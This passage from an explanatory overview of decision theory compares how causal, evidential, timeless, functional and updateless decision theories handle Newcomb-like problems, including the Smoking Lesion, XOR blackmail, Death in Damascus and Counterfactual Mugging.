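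*Egan and Agents* tries to repair EDT instead. Its agent looks for facts that matter to her and that her choice can't influence, and asks whether treating her choice as evidence about them would mislead her. If it would, she gives each fact the same probability under every option. With this rule, Coco eats his chocolate. But if the agent treats the contents of box B the same way, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so this repair also costs her the million.

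### When the lesion changes how people reason

Neal thinks Ahmed is wrong to rule out a lesion that works by changing which theory people follow. In Neal's story, everyone wants to smoke, though much less than they want to avoid cancer, and everyone knows that smoking and cancer are correlated but neither causes the other. A trial that assigned smoking at random found no effect on cancer rates. Interviews find that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires, so only how they decide is left to explain the correlation. The lesion inclines people towards CDT or some other rule that favours smoking, while people without it mostly reason in a way that favours abstaining.

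Everyone has the same desire to smoke, so the agent can't tell from hers whether she has the lesion. Her decision is her first evidence either way, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. CDT still recommends smoking. So does functional decision theory (FDT), because the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision function outputs.

| | Lesion affects desire | Lesion affects decision rule | Newcomb's problem |
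|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Smoke | Smoke | Two boxes |
| EDT | Smoke, if she knows her desire | Abstain | One box |
| FDT | Smoke | Smoke | One box |

The decision-rule version is closer to Newcomb's problem, where the participants also share the relevant beliefs and desires. They all want money and know the rules, so if they choose differently, they must reason differently or make mistakes.

Neal answers Ahmed's argument by making everyone in the story aware of the correlation. Eells had a different objection, that a common cause can affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her choice of decision rule, because being rational already settles which rule she uses. Neal replies that this would hold only if people never made mistakes about decision theory. Many careful people have been wrong about Newcomb's problem for decades, whichever side is right.

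Neal would smoke in both versions, and he asks how an evidentialist could smoke in one and abstain in the other. She can answer that in the version where she smokes, she already has evidence of the lesion from her craving before she chooses, and in the other she has no such evidence. But this commits her to giving up, in the second version, a pleasure that she knows can't harm her.

Neal connects this to Newcomb's problem through an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor estimates how many people in a large population would take one box and fills everyone's box B if most would. Suppose you know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, think each equally likely, and consider yourself typical. If you take one box, your probability that most people would do the same rises from 50% to 80%. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

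Yet in any one population, everyone finds the same thing in box B, and the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The objection that two-boxers end up poorer therefore doesn't apply here. Neal concludes that you should take both boxes in this case, and also in the standard problem when the predictor relies on statistics about different categories of people. A one-boxer can resist extending the conclusion to the standard problem, because one-boxers end up richer again when the predictor forecasts each person's choice individually.

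Newcomb's Soda, the ice-cream problem described earlier, falls between the desire and decision-rule versions. The soda works through an unconscious desire, so the drinker has no tickle to notice. The forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* accepts that evidential reasoning favours chocolate, which means giving up the $1,000 that comes with vanilla. It admits this may be counterintuitive but argues that evidential reasoning is still the winning approach.

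A commenter on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* objects that an EDT agent should look only at the record of other EDT agents. If EDT recommends chocolate, they all eat chocolate, but the trial gave only half of them the soda with the prize. Eating chocolate is therefore no evidence of having won among EDT agents, and an agent who realises this may as well eat vanilla and collect $1,000.

### Who are the smokers?

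Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to the Smoking Lesion. If the agent lives in a population of EDT agents, nobody smokes, so smoking isn't correlated with the lesion, and the probabilities she relies on when she abstains are false. They would be true only if she lived, without knowing it, among people who decide differently from her.

She would also have to be ignorant of her own desires. To formalize the problem, Yudkowsky and Soares had to give the agent one of two sets of values and hide from her which she has. In one set she likes smoking, and in the other smoking is worth minus $1. Eells had complained that this is unrealistic, and they agree. They call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only because of its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* also backs away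 from the example, which its author had earlier used against EDT.

Sjölander's model of the problem also needs some people who follow neither CDT nor EDT. He notices a circularity in requiring an EDT agent's beliefs to be correct. The agent's beliefs about what smokers are like determine whether she smokes, and whether agents like her smoke determines what smokers are like. He doesn't think this is a paradox, because the beliefs come first and the facts may turn out to match them. But the facts may also not match, because if everyone abstains in the belief that smoking is a sign of the lesion, there are no smokers for the belief to be true of.

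A defender of the original problem can reply that this objection would also rule out good evidence. Suppose that everything we knew about jumping off cliffs came from people who were drunk at the time. A sober EDT agent shouldn't ignore that evidence just because those people weren't using EDT. The evidentialist therefore needs a reason to discard the data on smokers but keep the data on drunk jumpers. One plausible reason is that the harm from a fall doesn't depend on how someone came to jump, whereas smoking is a sign of the lesion only because of how people come to smoke. An EDT agent who knows this has grounds for treating the cases differently, though she relies on some causal knowledge to do so.

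### The Cosmic Ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares think the lesion story is a bad illustration of a real weakness in EDT, so they offer other tests. In the Cosmic Ray problem, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

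Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. If she took the $100, it would almost certainly be because a ray had hit her, so she values that option at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. She takes the $1, and her belief turns out to be correct. CDT and FDT agents ignore the correlation and take the $100.

Requiring ratifiability doesn't help her, because both choices are ratifiable. An agent who is sure she will choose $1 regards taking $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray, and an agent who is sure she will choose $100 regards taking $1 as a sign of one.

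However, the EDT agent turns down the $100 only if she starts with an extreme belief about herself. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes the $100 as long as she thinks there is more than about a nine-in-a-million chance that she is someone who would choose it. An evidentialist can blame the belief instead of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think the theory is at fault for making her choice depend on such a belief at all, and they credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with observing that extreme enough beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything.

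### XOR blackmail

Their other test doesn't require the agent to be nearly certain of a bad choice. It comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the agent would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

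- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she won't pay.

The agent has just received the letter, which explains this rule. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.

An EDT agent pays because, given that the letter has arrived, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has termites and loses $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying doesn't get rid of termites. An FDT agent also refuses, since her decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites.

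Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. The cost of each way of responding to the letter is then:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Payers have termites as often as refusers do, but lose $990 more on average. Anyone who can predict an EDT agent this well can take $1,000 from her whenever her house is free of termites.

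The tickle defence doesn't help her. In the smoking case, once she knew about her craving, smoking gave her no further evidence about the lesion. Here, the predictor's rule connects the termites to the payment itself, so given the letter, the house has termites if and only if she refuses to pay, however well she knows her own desires.

Ratification doesn't help either. Even if she is sure she will pay, she still thinks refusing would mean she has termites, so paying still looks best. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) constructs a Smoking Lesion with the same feature. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. An EDT agent then abstains, and would stand by that choice even if she knew she was going to make it.

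The argument against ratification assumes a perfect predictor. If the predictor read her decision but was sometimes wrong about what she would do, paying would not be ratifiable, for the same reason that one-boxing isn't ratifiable against a 99% accurate predictor. But an evidentialist who wants to one-box can't use this to defend ratification, because ratification would also rule out one-boxing.

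Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way left to stop the agent from paying is to make her certain that she won't. They cite Joyce's objection to this kind of defense, which is that EDT isn't the correct theory of rational choice if it works only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

A defender of plain EDT can point out that everyone who gets the letter and pays loses $1,000, while everyone who gets it and refuses loses $1,000,000. One-boxers make the same kind of comparison when they ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. But here this comparison leaves out all the refusers who lost nothing because the predictor never wrote to them.

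Another reply is to keep EDT but change when the agent uses it. Demski calls a theory "updateless" when the agent uses it once, at the beginning, to choose a policy that covers every later observation. An updateless EDT agent compares the two rows of the table before any letter arrives. At that point, her choice of policy is not evidence about whether she has termites, so she chooses to refuse. Demski had long considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but because updateless EDT handles it, he no longer thinks it decides between them. The agent must still follow her policy when the letter comes, even though she will then be certain that refusing means she has termites.

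### Demski's smoking robots

In 2017 Demski looked for a problem that updateless EDT would get wrong. He started from an idea that extends the tickle defence. If an agent could observe everything that went into her decision, her act would give her no further evidence about its causes, and CDT and EDT would agree. Real agents can't observe all of it, so an EDT agent treats her act as evidence about the rest, a mistake that a CDT agent avoids by ignoring that evidence. Demski thought the ordinary Smoking Lesion was too badly posed to support this idea, so he built a stronger version, or "steelman".

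*Smoking Lesion Steelman* replaces the smokers with robots. Half of them love smoking and value it at +10, and the other half value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot has a belief component and a decision component. The decision component uses the robot's values, but the belief component can't access them or observe the decision being made. A robot can therefore act on its love of smoking without knowing that it loves smoking, and it has no tickle to notice.

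Demski also assumes that every robot very occasionally picks an act at random. Robots that don't love smoking smoke only on those occasions. If the smoke-lovers did the same, smoking would be no evidence that the hunter was coming, so they would start to smoke. If they smoked whenever they could, smoking would be strong evidence of it, so they would stop.

A commenter worked through the algebra, checked it with a simulation, and found that the smoke-lovers almost never smoke, though they do so one and a half times as often as the other robots. Smoke-lovers then make up 60% of the robots that smoke. A smoke-lover therefore expects 0.6 × (−100) + 10 = −50 from smoking, the same as from abstaining, so it is indifferent. If 95% of all robots were smoke-lovers, they would smoke about 53% of the time.

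A smoke-lover that follows CDT simply smokes. The hunter destroys it either way, so it ends up with −90 instead of −100.

The objection about a population of EDT agents doesn't apply here, because smoking is still evidence of being a smoke-lover even if every robot follows EDT and knows the true statistics. Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help either, since a robot doesn't know its own values even when it is first switched on. He concludes that this problem seems to need CDT.

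One commenter replied with a version in which CDT does worse. Suppose a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy it and loses 90 otherwise, while abstaining is worth zero. The other robots never want to smoke. A CDT smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so it expects −40 from smoking and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it expects +10 and smokes. The EDT robot is right, since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover.

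The commenter blamed both failures on how the robots calculate. A robot treats its values as unknown when it assigns probabilities, but then uses its actual values to score the outcomes. If it averaged over both sets of values instead, its choice would not be evidence of which set it had, and the problem would disappear.

Someone else defended CDT's answer by retelling the story with a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. A person who can't tell whether she is good or evil, and who thinks many people are evil, seems right to leave the sword alone. Demski thought a good theory should have an agent use the evidence its acts provide without trying to control its own values. He suggested a rule for doing this, but after the first commenter found an error in his calculation, he conceded that the rule achieved less than he had hoped.

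Demski admits that his robots are badly designed and says he would prefer an example without this flaw. Another commenter tried to supply one, in which an agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent starts with a 50% chance of success, but it can first give up 10 to run a computation that will change this estimate to 1% or 99%. A CDT agent would run the computation, which has an expected value of 34.5. The commenter claimed that an EDT agent would sometimes skip it, because finding itself attempting the mission would suggest that it had already computed a 99% chance of success.

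Demski answered that an EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, including that it hasn't run the computation yet. The commenter agreed that the example was based on a confusion, but still thought it gave a rough idea of how badly designed an agent has to be for CDT and EDT to recommend different actions.

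## How do timeless and functional decision theory tell a predictor from a lesion?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) add a node to the causal graph for the result of the agent's reasoning. This separates things that depend on how she decides from things that are only correlated with what she does. She compares her options by imagining different values for the node instead of different physical actions. The predictor's forecast depends on the node, and the lesion doesn't.

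Yudkowsky and Soares list Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among earlier works that explored similar ideas. Timelines Wiki records a blog post from May 2007 in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a procedure, apparently devised by Joshua Von Korff, that one-boxes and smokes. The TDT paper followed in 2010 and the FDT paper in 2017.

### A node for the answer to a sum

If two calculators on opposite sides of the world are each working out 6288 + 1048, and one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. No signal passes between them. They match because they are doing the same sum. They needn't share a design or even an origin, since humans could have built one and aliens the other.

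An ordinary causal graph can't represent this, as Yudkowsky argues using a similar pair of calculators that multiply 678 by 987. His argument also applies to the sum above. Suppose you inspect every transistor in both machines and find that they work, but you don't do the sum yourself. A trusted friend tells you the answer is either 7336 or 7363, and you think each equally likely.

In an ordinary causal graph, two events that don't cause each other can be correlated only through a common cause, and the correlation disappears once you know enough about that cause. Since you already know the complete physical state of both machines, the graph implies that their displays are independent, like two coin tosses, with a 25% chance that the first shows 7336 and the second 7363. But nobody would bet as if that were true. In Yudkowsky's version, you might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the calculator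 in Mongolia shows one of the two possible answers, but you wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if it shows that answer and a calculator on Neptune shows the other.

He solves this by adding a node for the answer itself, with an arrow to each display. You can't observe this node directly, but you can infer its value from either display or by doing the sum. The node stands for your uncertainty about the answer, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. He denies that adding it commits him to a realm of numbers that act on calculators.

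The node has to stand for a calculation with all its inputs filled in. "Multiply by three" gives different results for different numbers, but 678 × 987 always gives the same result. Yudkowsky calls the general method an algorithm and the fully specified calculation a computation.

### Putting the agent into the graph

Yudkowsky treats a decision as the output of a computation. His example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy, and puts the million in box B if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. He and the copy perform the same computation on the same inputs, so they must choose the same way, just as two working calculators must give the same answer. Yudkowsky's graph has one node for the output of this computation, with an arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

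Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand of these games. Whenever he sees a player take one box, he concludes that box B is full. When his own turn comes, he switches to a different graph, in which his choice has no connection with the forecast. Yudkowsky asks why Bob treats himself as a special case. To work out what he would get by one-boxing, Bob imagines taking one box while his copy takes two, so he is imagining one computation with two different outputs. A causal theorist can answer that forecasting what others will win and deciding what to do are different tasks, and that the do operator exists to keep them separate.

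A predictor can forecast an agent's choice without running an exact copy of the agent's computation, because a quick method can give the same answer as a slow one. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have worked out that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050 without adding them one by one. A predictor can also ignore details that make no difference to the choice, such as the colour of the walls. For predictors that are sometimes wrong, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability of error. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, because causal graphs are not well suited to representing how mathematical facts bear on each other.

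### Subjunctive dependence and the FDT rule

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the calculators subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function, whether or not either system causally affects the other.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, she would have written something else had the display been different. A coincidence involves no dependence. If the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had she bought a green one.

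The twin prisoner's dilemma applies this to people. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. An FDT agent reasons that her twin is reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place.

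Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) sums up the theory as a search for whichever output would work out best if every copy of the agent's algorithm produced it. As a formula, the rule is to choose the *a* that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

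E, V and do have the same meanings as before: expectation, the value of the outcome, and an intervention on the graph. The other symbols are:

- ***a***: one of the acts open to the agent.
- ***x***: what she has observed.
- **P**: her probabilities, including those she gives to the results of calculations she hasn't done.
- **G**: a graph with arrows for both causal dependence and dependence on the output of a function.
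- **FDT(P, G, x)**: the node for what the FDT procedure outputs when its inputs are P, G and *x*.

The graph G looks circular, because it contains a node for the output of a procedure that takes G as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent needs only a name for this output, not its value. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

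In the same notation, a CDT agent maximises E(V | do(Act = a), observation = x). She intervenes on the node for her physical act, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the node for the output of her decision procedure, which affects her act and anything else that depends on that output. The two theories also treat observations differently, which matters for Counterfactual Mugging but not for Newcomb's problem or the Smoking Lesion. In ordinary decisions, FDT agrees with both CDT and EDT.

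### Newcomb's problem

In an FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, the decision node has one arrow to her act and one to the forecast. The forecast determines the contents of box B, and those contents and her act determine her winnings.

First she sets the decision node to "one box". Her act becomes one-boxing, the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99, and she expects $990,000. Then she sets the node to "both boxes". The probability that box B is full falls to 0.01, and she expects $11,000, so she takes one box. An EDT agent gets the same figures by conditioning on her act, so Newcomb's problem alone can't distinguish FDT from EDT.

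An FDT agent who knows that she will take one box is 99% sure that the million is there, but she still doesn't switch to taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. The prospect of that extra $1,000 makes one-boxing unratifiable for a follower of Jeffrey. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for the FDT agent to take both boxes, her procedure would have to output "both boxes", and the forecast would then probably have been different too. So when she imagines taking both, she imagines finding box B empty, even though she is confident that it is full and doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal back in time.

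They answer the dominance argument in the same way. In their view, changing the act while holding the forecast fixed is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They also point out that each theory has its own version of dominance. If we compare acts by conditioning on them, as EDT does, abstaining "dominates" smoking. A two-boxer who appeals to dominance therefore relies on CDT's way of imagining alternatives, which is the point in dispute.

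### The Smoking Lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares give an FDT agent a different graph for the smoking lesion than for Newcomb's problem. If she used the Newcomb graph with its parts renamed, she would abstain from smoking.

In their version, people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and everyone else values it at minus $1. The agent's values are part of the input to her decision procedure, so two sets of values mean two different computations. Call their outputs S, for people who love smoking, and R, for everyone else. The lesion determines which of them controls her body:

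- If she has the lesion, she does what S says.
- If she doesn't, she does what R says.

She can't tell which computation she is running. Suppose she has the lesion. Let p be her probability that she has it, and q her probability that R is "smoke". She scores outcomes with the values of a person who loves smoking, though she doesn't know that these are her values. With the lesion, her 1% chance of avoiding cancer is worth $10,000, and without it her 99% chance is worth $990,000.

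If she sets S to "smoke", she expects

p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

If she sets S to "abstain", she expects

p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, because S controls what she does only if she has the lesion. If she thinks she is 50% likely to have it, smoking is better by $500. q makes no difference, since the same term appears in both sums.

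Someone without the lesion does the same calculation with the other values. For her, smoking is worse by (1 − p) × $1, so she abstains. In a population of FDT agents, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The story's statistics are therefore true in this population, though they would be false among EDT agents, and smoking is conclusive evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent with the lesion who knows this still smokes, because p is the same in her calculations for smoking and for abstaining.

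### What justifies leaving out the arrow?

The result depends on the graph having no arrow from the agent's decision procedure to the lesion or the cancer. If there were an arrow as strong as the one to the forecast in Newcomb's problem, smoking would be worth $11,000 and abstaining $990,000, so an FDT agent would abstain. The formula takes the graph as an input, so it can't be used to determine whether the arrow belongs there.

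Yudkowsky and Soares justify treating predictors and lesions differently by arguing that a predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and works out what she will choose, while a lesion does not. This argument is persuasive when the predictor runs a copy of the agent, but it is harder to apply when nobody knows how the predictor works.

The calculators suggest a more general test. Suppose you know everything about the physical cause that two events share, but you haven't worked out what the agent will decide. Would you still expect the events to match? You would for Andy and his copy, even after a complete scan at 7 a.m., just as you expect the calculators to agree after inspecting every transistor. But once you know whether someone has the lesion, learning that she smokes gives you no further information about her risk of cancer. The lesion explains the whole correlation without any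 shared computation.

Some predictors count as lesions by this test. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) holds that copies of one function give the same result for logical reasons, not causal ones, and that a predictor can be accurate without using any such copy. A draft of the paper gives the example of a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because changing the output of her decision procedure wouldn't change her eyes. A lesion would count as a predictor if a surgeon had forecast the agent's choice by modelling her reasoning and had given her the lesion whenever the forecast was "smoke". The graph would then need an arrow from her decision procedure to the lesion, and an FDT agent would not smoke.

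A lesion that changes how people reason, as in Neal's story, looks like a harder case, but Yudkowsky had already considered one in his chewing-gum version of the problem. He imagines that people without the gene follow plain EDT and avoid gum, while the gene makes its carriers follow a different procedure and chew it. His graph has a node for each procedure's output, and the gene determines which procedure a person runs. No arrow runs from the gene to either node, because a gene can change which calculation a brain performs but not the calculation's answer. No arrow runs from either node to the gene either. If the carriers' procedure had recommended avoiding gum, the same people would still have had the gene, and 99% of them would have died of abscesses instead of 89%.

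On this analysis, the evidentialist who avoids gum makes the same mistake as Bob. A carrier who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene" imagines changing her own choice while everyone else who runs the same procedure keeps chewing. If they all stopped together, avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene.

These arguments settle the clear cases but don't provide a method for drawing the graph. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Suppose a predictor scans the agent's brain and finds a feature that usually goes with one-boxing. If the feature is part of the reasoning that will produce her choice, the forecast depends on her decision procedure. If it merely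 accompanies that reasoning, the forecast is more like one based on eye colour. The predictor could have the same track record in both cases, but an FDT agent would take one box in the first and might take both in the second.

### From TDT to FDT

TDT and FDT give the same answers to these two problems for the same reason. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a forum post by Yudkowsky, states TDT's central idea that the agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation behind her decision. The two theories differ mainly in how fully they are set out.

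In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky describes TDT's procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to Jeffrey's ratifiability. FDT has an explicit formula and no ratifiability test. A TDT agent updates on what she has observed before she compares her options, while an FDT agent uses the observation only to identify the node to intervene on.

Yudkowsky also keeps his graphs separate from his rule for choosing. Anyone can use a graph with a node for Andy's computation to forecast what Andy will find in box B, and a causal theorist could accept that graph without accepting TDT. FDT doesn't separate the graph from the rule.

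### Cheating Death

Newcomb's problem is weak evidence for any theory because people disagree about the answer, so Levinstein and Soares looked for cases where they expected more agreement. MIRI announced their paper in *New paper* (2017), several months before the longer FDT paper appeared. Their paper also brought FDT into a leading philosophy journal.

The argument begins with a variant of Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus*. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you survive only if you and Death end up in different cities. Yesterday he perfectly predicted your choice and used that prediction to decide where to go. You value your life at $1,000.

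A CDT agent who expects to stay thinks Death is in Damascus, so she would rather flee. If she expects to flee, she would rather stay. On James Joyce's version of CDT, she goes back and forth until she is indifferent, which happens when she is 50.05% sure she will stay. She may then stay or flee, so she will sometimes pay $1 to die in Aleppo. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever her procedure sends her. She will die either way, so she stays and saves the dollar.

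Arif Ahmed's version makes the mistake more expensive. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 you can buy a truly random coin to choose your city. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so buying it gives you a 50% chance of survival and is worth $499. Anyone who doesn't buy it is certain to die. A CDT agent still refuses because, whatever she believes about where Death is, at least one city seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival for free, which is worth at least $500. EDT and FDT agents buy the coin.

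Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin too. They designed *Death on Olympus* to catch every standard version. Here you can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying brings a conversation with the gods. The payoffs, after the cost of the climb, are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
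| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing pays less than going to either city, so a CDT agent never climbs. She goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent considers only the outcomes in which Death predicted her correctly, which are worth $0, $0 and $500, and climbs. A committed two-boxer may not be persuaded, since the argument against climbing is the same dominance argument that she accepts in Newcomb's problem. The random coin is more awkward for her. Dominance doesn't favour keeping the dollar in that case, because each city is worse than the coin if Death is waiting there.

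The draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also discusses Joyce's *Murder Lesion*, in which you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30 because he will take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and the average payoff from shooting is about −16.7.

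Levinstein and Soares argue that the lesion can't affect what FDT recommends, since a fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one output. The lesion can affect who shoots only by sometimes bypassing the procedure. In their version, a person acts with probability y on a built-in impulse to shoot or hold fire, and otherwise follows FDT. FDT makes a difference only in the remaining cases, where one in five people has the lesion, as in the whole population. Shooting in those cases is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average, so recommending it adds 2 × (1 − y), and an FDT agent shoots.

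They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but blame factors outside the agent's control. Lewis defended two-boxers in much the same way when he said the million was already out of their reach. An FDT agent can use this defence for the lesion and reject it for Newcomb's problem only because she thinks the predictor's forecast depends on her decision procedure and the lesion doesn't.

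In one case, however, Andy Egan's *Psychopath Button*, Levinstein and Soares do draw an arrow from the decision procedure to a condition the agent was born with. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without them, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and you don't want to die. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath is partly a matter of how you would choose in situations like this. If so, whether you are one depends on what your decision procedure outputs, even though your choice can't cause you to have been born that way. An FDT agent reasons that if she pressed the button she would be a psychopath, so she doesn't press it.

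They acknowledge that psychopathy could instead be modelled as a condition that, like the murder lesion, sometimes controls people's actions by bypassing their reasoning. The arrow would then disappear, and an FDT agent would press the button if she thought psychopaths were rare enough.

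## How does updateless decision theory come to pay the Counterfactual Mugger?

An agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the Smoking Lesion, and still refuse to pay the $100 in Counterfactual Mugging. Omega's forecast depends on how she decides, as the predictor's does in Newcomb's problem. But the forecast affects her winnings only if the coin landed heads, and she knows that it landed tails.

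Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this by having her judge policies using the probabilities she held before she observed anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might receive. She picks the best policy and does what it prescribes for the observation she received.

### Why a TDT agent refuses

In a TDT agent's graph, the node for her computation has arrows to her act and to Omega's forecast. The $10,000 depends on both the forecast and the coin.

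Before she compares her options, she updates on the fact that the coin landed tails, so heads has probability zero. Setting the node to "pay" still changes the forecast, but the forecast no longer affects how much money she gets. Paying is worth

0 × $10,000 + 1 × (−$100) = −$100,

and refusing is worth nothing. These are the same figures that CDT and EDT agents get, so she refuses too.

In July 2009, four months after Nesov posted the problem, Yudkowsky included it in a list of problems he couldn't solve with TDT. He wanted a theory that paid Omega, but said he had no general one that did. A reader suggested choosing the policy that would do best across all the states the world might pass through, which is close to what UDT became. The reader reported trying for four hours to turn this into a usable formalism, without success.

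LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. It also reports an argument by Yudkowsky for paying if Omega keeps coming back, since paying now improves the agent's chance of winning $10,000 in a later round. A CDT agent could also pay for that reason. The argument doesn't apply to Nesov's version, in which the agent never meets Omega again.

TDT does better on some other problems in which the agent has already seen something relevant. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that the theory solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he has seen in the literature, including Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded agent only if the driver expects to be paid afterwards. TDT probably solves this problem because the driver forecasts the agent's decision, so her rescue depends on it. When she imagines deciding not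 to pay, she can also imagine that the driver left her behind. In the Counterfactual Mugging, the coin doesn't depend on her decision, so it stays on tails whatever she imagines choosing.

### Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, published a solution in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky (2016) credits Dai and Nesov as its co-inventors.

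Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S takes as input a string, X, containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and outputs a decision, Y. The agent chooses by working out what would follow if S returned Y when given X.

S's output has direct consequences for any program that runs S on X as one of its steps, since that program will receive Y and continue from there. It also has logical consequences for programs that never run S but run a different algorithm that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first part of S's output.

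The physical world can be treated as one more program that runs S somewhere. The agent may not know which program describes her world, so she has a list of candidates, each with a weight. The first version of the theory, now called UDT1, has four steps:

1. Receive the input X, but leave the weights of the candidate programs as they were.
2. For each possible output Y, estimate how all the programs would run if S returned Y on input X.
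3. Work out the expected utility of each Y from these estimates.
4. Return the Y with the highest expected utility.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity in the third step as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible E. Each E is a complete account of how all the programs on the list might run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

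Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and doesn't say how it works. Real agents can't deduce everything that follows from supposing that an algorithm returns a particular output, so they need some way to estimate it. Dai lists how to do this as an open problem, along with how to translate what somebody wants from the physical world into preferences about programs.

### The mugging as a pair of programs

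Dai's example of the algorithm at work is Counterfactual Mugging. The agent starts with $100, and there are two programs with a weight of one half each. Dai swaps the two sides of the coin, but with Nesov's labels they run as follows:

- **Tails:** run S on the input "tails". If it returns "pay", subtract $100 from her balance.
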